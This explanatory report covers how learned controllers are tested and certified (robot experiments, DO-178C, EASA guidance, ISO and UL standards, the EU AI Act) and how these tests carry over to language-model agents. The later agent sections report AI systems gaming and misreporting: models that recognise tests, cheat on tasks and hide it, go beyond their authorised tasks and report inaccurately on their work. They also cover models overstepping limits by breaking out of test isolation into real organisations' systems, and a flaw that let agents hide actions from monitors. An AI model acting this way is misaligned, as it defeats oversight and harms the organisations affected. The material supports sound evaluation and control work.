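Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three controllers succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but only 45%, 40% and 35% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1. The simulator would be reliable for choosing among these controllers, but it would overstate every success rate by a factor of two. Deciding whether to deploy one of them requires the real rate, or at least a measured correction.

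### Proved safety and performance on a real robot

Training a controller to meet a provable guarantee can make it perform its task less well. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. Its network receives 541 distance readings from a laser scanner and chooses among seven commands, such as "stay", "forward" or "left backward".

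The researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and three to obey increasingly strict safety requirements. Each requirement forbids a forward command when something is less than 20 centimetres away in the front part of the scan. Level 1 applies only when at least three neighbouring readings show the object, while levels 2 and 3 apply when even one does. The other readings can take any value up to three metres at levels 1 and 2, and up to four metres at level 3. During training, the researchers used interval arithmetic to bound each network's output over all these readings, so the final networks came with a proof that they met their requirements.

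| | Ordinary training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 98.8% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out data | 84.7% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 53.2% |
| Real scenarios completed | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Only the ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, which included driving around boxes and along a narrow hallway. But it was also the only one without a guarantee. The researchers found a set of readings that made it command "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, a weakness the seven successful runs had not exposed.

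With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven and five successes could be due to chance. However, the lower accuracy on 570 held-out samples also suggests a real difference, and the stricter networks failed every scenario that the level 1 network failed. Level 3 is a less useful comparison because that network had not learned its training data. The results may also depend on the particular networks, since the paper reports only one for each level.

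The proof covers individual commands, not the robot's motion. A robot that never moved would satisfy all three requirements, and so would one that reversed into a wall. The failures at levels 1 and 2 happened while the robot was driving forward, in conditions close to those where the requirement forbids it. The training method may account for part of the lost performance, because the loose bounds of interval arithmetic can penalise a network for forward commands that it would never give. A method with tighter bounds might preserve more of the robot's performance.

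Lechner and colleagues found a similar loss in a second network, which recognised the person's hand signals in camera images. They trained it to withstand changes to every pixel that people cannot see, this time without a proof that it would. Training it against changes of one brightness step left the number of mistakes in the real scenarios at two, but training it against changes of two steps raised the number to 18.

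Shi and colleagues retrained a walking robot against an adversary that disturbed its movement in simulation. The robot lost almost no accuracy, but the training did not prove that it was robust. Lechner and colleagues instead constrained the network's output for whole sets of sensor readings, including many that the robot might never encounter.

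## Certification standards for conventional and learned controllers

Before approving a controller for civil aircraft, an aviation authority requires successful trials and examines how the developers arrived at the design and whether they can justify each part of it. For a conventional flight controller, one body of evidence shows that the software meets its requirements, and another shows that the control law in those requirements is a good one.

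### Requirements, code and tests under DO-178C

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011. The European version, ED-12C, is equivalent, according to EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*. Engineers first classify the software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. They then write requirements, refine them into a detailed design and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. For the drone, one requirement might be to hold the last thrust for a second if the altimeter reading is invalid.

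Engineers derive the tests from the requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the abnormal conditions they have to examine. They then measure how much of the code's structure these tests exercised, and the required coverage depends on the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required structural coverage |
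|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | None | None |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Three tests meet the level A rule: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. Coverage is a check on the tests and requirements, because if the tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

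Authorities rely on this process because testing alone can't show the reliability they need. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software and instead prescribes more work at the higher levels.

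Even for a conventional controller, structural coverage doesn't show that the control law is right. The hand-written drone rule is a single line of code, so one test covers it completely, whether the number in it is 10 or the much weaker 1. Engineers show that the number is right by other means, such as stability margins (the 6 dB and 45 degree rule), simulation and flight tests.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

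The two-neuron network from the section on formal verification takes only a few statements:

1. Set a = 5x + 1. If a is negative, set it to 0.
2. Set b = 5x − 1. If b is negative, set it to 0.
3. Set u = 1 − a + b.

At x = −1, both a and b are negative and the output u is 1. At x = 1, both are positive and u is −1. These two tests run every statement and produce both outcomes of both decisions. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also meet the level A rule.

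If training had produced the constants −2 and −4 in place of +1 and −1, both tests would still give the same outputs, with full coverage. But at x = 0 the network would command a push of 1 when it should command none, and the plant x' = x + u would settle at 0.75 instead of zero.

Larger networks do not need more tests for full coverage, because the program usually runs the same few lines in a loop for every unit. A single input that leaves one unit active and another inactive then produces both outcomes of the decision in that loop. The input x = 0 does this for the correct two-neuron network, and almost any input would do it for an ACAS Xu network with 300 units. A network of tanh units may contain no decisions.

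Some researchers have proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead of the lines of code they execute. In the example, x = 1 activates both neurons in the correct and faulty versions, so this measure misses the fault too.

Tracing code to requirements also fails, because nobody can explain thousands of fitted weights the way an engineer can explain each constant in the drone rule. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two industry bodies writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, lists this among the gaps in current certification. A machine produces the detailed design, and the parts of that design do not correspond directly to functions that the aircraft needs. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US regulator, likewise attributes the difficulty to systems that achieve their performance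 "by learning rather than design".

DO-178C is still useful for certifying the program that runs the network, where a memory fault or a late calculation can be as dangerous as a bad weight, but the weights need other evidence.

### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out such evidence in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives. A company that applies for approval has to define the operating domain and show that its test data cover the whole of it. Several further objectives concern changed conditions:

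- Stability: the company tests how fluctuations such as sensor noise affect the network's output, throughout the operating domain.
- Robustness: the company tests adverse conditions, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs.
- Implementation: the company repeats the stability and robustness tests on the version that will run on the aircraft.

"Stability" here refers only to the network's output. A network can meet this objective and still destabilise an aircraft, because the objective involves no feedback loop. Closed-loop behaviour must be assessed by testing the whole system, for which EASA refers to existing methods.

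EASA also expects the performance tests to cover all pairs of operating-domain parameters. With six parameters at five levels each, 25 well-chosen runs can cover every pair of levels, while the full grid takes 15,625. Those 25 runs include only a fifth of the possible level combinations for any three parameters, so they can easily miss a failure that occurs only when heavy payload, strong wind and a long delay coincide. The result also depends on how finely the applicant divides each parameter's range.

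Another objective requires a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in training. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

G < √[(d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

Here G is the gap between the two error rates, N is the number of training samples, d measures the complexity of the family of networks, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Suppose d is 13,000, about the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network. With a million samples and δ = 0.05, the error rate in operation could be up to 26 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this to one point would take about 1.6 billion samples.

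EASA acknowledges that generalization bounds that depend on a network's size are often too loose for large networks. In the meantime, it accepts bounds from a large separate test set, which don't depend on network size. Both kinds assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a controller's own actions change the inputs it receives.

The concept paper sets no minimum for robustness or stability. Applicants define the metrics and acceptable levels and document them in their plans. The perturbations in the stability tests should represent the operating domain. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning during operation, which would exclude the adaptive network on NASA's NF-15B.

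The binding rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but as of 10 September EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

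The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, is the first to cover reinforcement learning. It also covers operations in which no human is present.

### ARP6983 and ED-324

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to close the gap between system-level safety requirements and the software standards. An August 2025 presentation describes Draft 7, which covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Developers may use it only up to assurance level C, so a failure may have at most a major effect.

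Most of the learned flight controllers in the previous section would fall outside this scope, because reinforcement learning is left to a second issue and a network that moves an airliner's control surfaces directly would usually need level A. A conventional backup may avoid the need for a level A network. The existing system standard, ARP4754B, allows a level C component to serve a function whose loss would be catastrophic if an independent level A component can prevent that loss on its own.

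The draft standard takes what the two bodies call a performance-based approach. Engineers derive performance and error thresholds from the particular system's safety requirements. The standard prescribes the process for meeting those thresholds but gives no general figure for robustness.

The schedule has slipped. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due at the end of June 2027.

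### Road vehicles and other autonomous products

Kuutti and colleagues tested an imitation-trained car controller that kept accelerating towards a braking car, although every part of it worked as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, where the intended function is inadequate for the situation. Under the standard, developers look for triggering conditions, such as a lead car that brakes hard while the gap is still long. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then use simulation and long road tests to look for unknown ones, and they continue monitoring after the sale.

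Under ISO 21448, developers derive their own acceptance criteria, such as how often a given hazardous behaviour may occur, and base their testing targets on these criteria, because the standard does not supply the figures.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for vehicle components that use AI. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, it describes safety-related properties that developers can use "to construct a convincing safety assurance claim". It focuses on machine learning in general and omits the details of particular methods such as deep networks. In a worked example from BSI, the developers of a network that recognises traffic signs refine its safety requirements, produce evidence at each stage of its life, and assemble that evidence into an argument.

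UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres its assessment on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The first edition appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023. Developers write the safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it. Developers also choose indicators to monitor in service, which can reveal that an assumption in the argument was wrong. For example, if the argument relies on rain being rare, the operator counts rainy days. The standard lists topics and hazards that the safety case has to address but sets no pass mark for safety.

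The British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) also publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems and has adapted them to reinforcement learning. One objective used to refer to training, test and verification data. It now requires a system to tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs, which also suits a policy that generates its own training data.

### ISO/IEC 24029 and the EU AI Act

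The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, including to check reachability. ISO (2025) circulated Part 3, on statistical methods, as a draft. The series helps a tester state and check a property, but the user has to decide which property matters and how large a perturbation the network must withstand.

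Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law but is the least specific of these texts. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The article names backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, and separate provisions of the Act require monitoring after sale. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, which is why *Lost in Vagueness* examines what "robustness" could mean.

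These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as safety components in the supply of electricity or water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 15 applies to aircraft and cars indirectly, through each sector's own rules. EASA therefore presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

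The table summarises the position in late 2026.

| Document | Status | Evidence it accepts | Numerical threshold | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In force | Traced requirements, tests, structural coverage | Full coverage at levels A to C | Whether the control law is good |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, with binding rules proposed | Coverage of the operating domain, stability and robustness tests, performance bounds | None for robustness | Metrics, perturbation sizes, acceptable levels |
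| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Controlled learning process, performance against system requirements | Only those set for each system | Deriving the thresholds from the safety assessment |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Scenario tests, simulation, road tests, monitoring in use | None | Acceptance criteria and testing targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Safety properties assembled into an argument | None | Choice of properties and methods |
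| UL 4600 | Published | Safety case, independent assessment, monitoring in use | None | The argument and its indicators |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published, part 3 a draft in 2025 | Statistical, formal and empirical robustness measures | None | The property and size of perturbation |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Declared accuracy, robustness measures such as backups | None | What level is "appropriate" |

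### Fixed thresholds or an argument for each system

Flight control offers a precedent for fixed thresholds, since the same pair of stability margins has been used for many kinds of aircraft for decades. Anyone can check whether a loop has 6 dB of gain margin, and the figure means the same thing whichever manufacturer reports it. Under the newer documents, the company that builds a controller also chooses the test perturbations and the pass level. EASA requires companies to document these choices in advance, which makes it harder to pick a level that the controller already meets. Even so, two similar controllers could be approved with very different levels of robustness.

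The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that AI does not justify a lower level of control or understanding, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

Supporters of case-by-case arguments reply that nobody yet knows what the common number should measure. Gain and phase margins suit a loop that engineers can linearise, but they have no obvious equivalent for a camera-based controller facing wet tarmac. The numbers used in flight control also came from experience with earlier aircraft, and learned controllers have no comparable service record. A controller can also have good numbers and still be faulty. NASA's L1 controller met its delay requirement but oscillated in flight, and the saturated tanh controller has excellent margins but can diverge.

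Developers can also train a controller specifically to meet a numerical threshold. When Lechner and colleagues trained the person-following robot to meet provable requirements, it lost much of its ability to do its job, so a strict threshold set too early could favour worse controllers.

The weakness of a written argument is that the people who write it usually believe the conclusion before they start. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. UL 4600's independent assessment and monitoring in use are meant to prevent this, but both depend on assessors who understand the system well enough to find what is missing. Developers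 of frontier AI models also use safety cases and face the same problem.

Inconsistent definitions make either approach harder. Nolte and Salem (2025) warn that regulations for automated driving give contradictory definitions of "safety" and "AI-based system", which can put companies in more tightly regulated markets at a disadvantage. Agreed measurements would help both approaches, since an argument also needs comparable evidence. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes an attempt with the company Wayve to standardise how testers assess datasets for self-driving vehicles against the operating domain.

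The two approaches can be combined, and flight control already does this to some extent. SAE AS94900 allows half the usual margins if engineers analyse the effect of large uncertainties, so a detailed argument can partly replace the fixed margin. For a learned controller in a fast inner loop, a regulator could require a minimum disk margin at every operating point where linearisation is valid, along with a safety case covering large movements, saturation and unusual inputs. Junnarkar and colleagues' method can certify such a margin, though so far only for a small network and a weak requirement. For controllers that work from camera images, regulators would first have to agree on what to measure.

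## Applying these tests to general-purpose AI agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model receives a task in words and produces a request to use a tool, such as a database search. A program called the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then produces its next request. Each action changes what the model reads next, so the agent works in a closed loop like a drone's, where mistakes can accumulate.

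Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message and the shop's refund policy, looks up the order, and can refund the money. Most control engineering terms apply to this agent, except "stability margin".

| Control term | Drone | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Airframe and rotors | Order database, payment system and customer |
| Measurement | Height and speed | Messages, policy text and tool results |
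| Action | Thrust | A tool request or a reply |
| Perturbation | Extra payload, late readings | A renamed database field, a failed payment request, an outdated policy |
| Unit of the margin | Seconds of delay, factor of gain | None in general use |
| Operating domain | Ranges of payload, delay and wind | Permitted customers, requests, tools and amounts |

The scaffold is part of the controller because it determines what the model reads and how often it can retry, so a test result applies to the model and scaffold together. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) takes the comparison between agents and controllers furthest. It sorts perturbations by the parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, such as states, observations and actions. This process is the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.

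The operating domain is harder to define. The shop can limit its agent to orders from the last 90 days and refunds of up to 100 euros, and the payment system can enforce the refund limit whatever the model requests. But nobody can list every way a customer might phrase a complaint, and a general-purpose agent accepts any task that its tools allow. A domain such as "office work" is too vague for a tester to know which conditions to sample.

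### Why rewording a task gives no margin

A delay margin or disk margin covers all changes smaller than the margin. To define a comparable margin for agents, a tester would need a scale of perturbations on which passing at one size is evidence of passing at smaller sizes.

Rewording a task provides no such scale. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share one word and ask for the same thing, while deleting "not" from "do not refund late orders" reverses the instruction. Software can assign a number to the difference between two sentences, but the tester would still have to show that an agent that handles rewordings at one distance also handles those at all shorter distances.

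Changes to tools can violate this condition too. In *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), rewriting a tool's description reduced the success of the model Hunyuan-3-High about four times as much as adding or removing a whole tool. A missing tool is obvious, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error.

Some perturbations do have a usable scale, such as the share of tool requests that fail. Suppose a task needs ten successful requests, each request fails with probability q, and the agent tries each one up to three times. It then completes the task with probability

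(1 − q³)¹⁰

Suppose a shop's agent must complete ten requests to finish a task and can try each one up to three times. It finishes the task 92% of the time if a fifth of attempts fail, and 26% of the time if half do. If the shop requires 90%, the agent can tolerate a failure rate of up to about 22%, and an agent that passes at that rate would also pass at any lower one. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in a real outage all three attempts would probably fail.

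Testers can measure such a limit by raising the failure rate in steps. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses sweeps like this, varying one source of difficulty at a time, and also applies several together. Combined tests matter because *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that an agent's performance under mixed perturbations cannot be inferred from the weaker of its separate results. A set of single-factor limits for an agent would therefore miss the effect of simultaneous changes, as separate gain and phase margins do.

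### What perturbation tests have found

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. The second set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. There were three kinds of perturbation:

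- Faults: tool requests failed or returned errors with a probability of 20%.
- Environment: field names, date formats and the layout of responses changed.
- Instructions: a language model wrote five paraphrases of each task with the same meaning.

The robustness score is the success rate under a perturbation divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed formats, but their scores for paraphrases varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern counterintuitive, since models handled real technical failures better than superficial changes in wording. They caution that their tests cover only some of the format changes an agent encounters in use.

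The score compares averages, so it can hide changes in which tasks fail, as the failure rate did for the retrained two-legged robot.

Rabanser and colleagues also ran each unchanged task five times. They measured an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it solved the task. Five successes out of five give a consistency of 1, and four give 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers removed deliberate randomness from the output wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how a server schedules its arithmetic can change a run.

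Xu and colleagues perturbed more parts of the loop, changing the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the tools. Each change removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or introduced an error, for a total of 12 combinations. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the task could still be solved. When a change removed necessary information, the agent had to ask for it.

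Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon has tasks that span several software applications. The table shows some of the scores, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Model | APEX-Agents, unchanged | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, unchanged | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 (6%) | 34.0 | 29.7 (13%) |
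| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 (16%) | 32.0 | 28.3 (12%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 (4%) | 32.0 | 24.1 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 (47%) | 28.0 | 21.4 (24%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 (3%) | 32.0 | 23.0 (28%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 (27%) | 16.0 | 7.1 (56%) |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 (22%) | 25.0 | 18.4 (26%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unchanged APEX-Agents tasks and the largest drop when they were changed. Kimi-K3 had the smallest drop there, but it failed most of the unchanged tasks, and it ranked only in the middle on Toolathlon. Among the five models with detailed results, problems in the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request was by far the most harmful change on Toolathlon. A robustness ranking from one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another,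 much as the ranking of video controllers changed between networks.

Success rates also don't measure the extra work an agent does to recover from a perturbation. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a perturbation, it used on average 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than when it succeeded without one. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

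Individual results from this study are uncertain. GLM-5.2's score of 16 on Toolathlon corresponds to four solved tasks out of 25, so one more or fewer would change its loss considerably. Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair of runs to the perturbation, but each model attempted each perturbed task only once. Even without a perturbation, an agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 16% chance of succeeding in one run and failing in the next. The same problem affects their close reading of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the main finding, that the agent rarely questioned altered information, comes from the agent's recorded reasoning and not from the number of failures.

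*ToolRobustBench* seems to contradict the high scores for fault tolerance. In its 15,456 test cases, agents had high success in normal conditions, but robustness fell sharply under perturbation, especially when the perturbation affected a tool's output. A likely explanation is that an agent can retry after an error message but gets no warning when a wrong result looks normal. The two studies also used different tasks, and those in *ToolRobustBench* take a single step with simple local tools.

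### Agents that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the controller would behave the same way in service, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently. According to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, their software recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on real roads.

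A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to do so. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that during an experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour, so a good result may partly reflect the model's recognition of the test.

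The error caused by an agent recognising tests depends on the share of tests it recognises. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%, close to the true 10%. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate is 0.5%, and running more tests will not correct the error. The agent's written reasoning is an incomplete measure of recognition, since the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

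A test that finds no misbehaviour can become harder to interpret as models improve. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

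Volkswagen's case suggests comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in service. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, after a model had misbehaved in internal use, by replaying some of those sessions with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only those OpenAI judged to be low severity. The replay used realistic conditions, but it covered only failures OpenAI already knew about.

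### Scores that depend on the rules

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

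| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The interval is very wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. Fixing the scoring rule in advance would not settle which figure describes the model. METR also says that prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions could change the score even under one rule.

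The learned J-turn controller's results also depended heavily on the pass criterion. Unlike that controller, an agent can act on the test itself, for example by looking for the expected answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings and deployment decisions also vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software environment and the judge. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, used a language model to judge safety violations and list its reliability among the limitations of their study.

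### Tests that reach real systems

An agent sends the same kind of command to a simulated computer as to a real one, so a wrong network setting can let a simulated test affect real systems without the tester noticing. This cannot happen with a simulated drone, because its commands go only to the simulator.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

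The models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise, which is the reverse of recognising a test. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that a target was real. Another suspected that its target was real but then decided it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. A tester who watches for average behaviour could easily overlook events this rare, and Anthropic found them only by going back through old runs.

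Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

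These incidents reveal a conflict between realism and isolation. Realistic surroundings make a test harder to recognise and its results easier to transfer, but they make it harder for an agent to tell when it has left the test. Anthropic suggests telling the model exactly which systems are in scope and monitoring runs as they happen. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

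### Staged release and safety cases

OpenAI now divides development into stages that resemble envelope expansion. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research in isolated environments, then use by employees, then release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance. Safety depends mostly on isolation at first, and more on the model's own behaviour as its access grows.

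Giving a model to employees or customers is a much larger step than slightly increasing an aircraft's speed, because users can immediately set it tasks that no tester tried. The reviews can still stop a release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests, a month before its planned release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. News accounts give no scores or pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

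OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the developers use the failures as training data, they will need new tests, just as they would after retraining a walking robot.

Both escapes at OpenAI happened before any release, so a check at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) therefore proposes that companies write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, ideally a safety case, the kind of argument that UL 4600 requires for autonomous products. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

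The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises proposed guidelines under which developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and attack their own isolated environments to find gaps. Developers would keep tamper-proof records, and monitors would automatically pause a run when they detect serious misbehaviour. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a rate at which training would stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use.

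OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and by November it listed them among its new processes. A safety case is only as good as its weakest assumption. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Mowshowitz doubts that the proposed safety cases would be enough, but he thinks they would be a large advance on current practice if OpenAI carried them out fully.

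### How far the engineering model holds

Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, argues in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that rigorous testing before deployment carries over well from aviation to AI. He also recommends aviation's practice of investigating accidents to prevent the next one rather than to assign blame. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry for their measures. They propose that an organisation require an agent to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a restricted pilot to full use, with stricter levels where no person checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a human assistant.

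The evidence gives limited support to the objection that separate requirements are unnecessary because more capable models will become reliable anyway. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others on average. But the overall relation between capability and performance loss was weak and not statistically significant, and two DeepSeek models with almost equal capability lost 4% and 47% on APEX-Agents. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of rapidly rising capability.

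A more serious objection is that engineering language makes poor measurements look precise. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether developers' tests measure the intended risk. She finds that developers' safety frameworks do not rigorously justify their numerical thresholds, and that red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, has fundamental limits. The 6 dB rule in flight control rests on decades of service with similar aircraft, whereas developers replace AI models within months. OpenAI favours safety cases but says that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

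METR's objection applies to pre-release testing in general. METR argues that an outside evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether training has made it better behaved or better at evading monitors, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The L1 controller that oscillated in flight had also passed its requirement, but it could not detect that it was being tested and change its behaviour.

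Rabanser and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing the wrong goals, and that good scores could be used to justify a premature release. They consider reliability tests necessary but not sufficient, and say these tests must accompany human oversight, isolation and monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also draws on safety-critical industries to rethink safety cases for frontier AI, and it too holds that a safety case concerns deployment in a given context.

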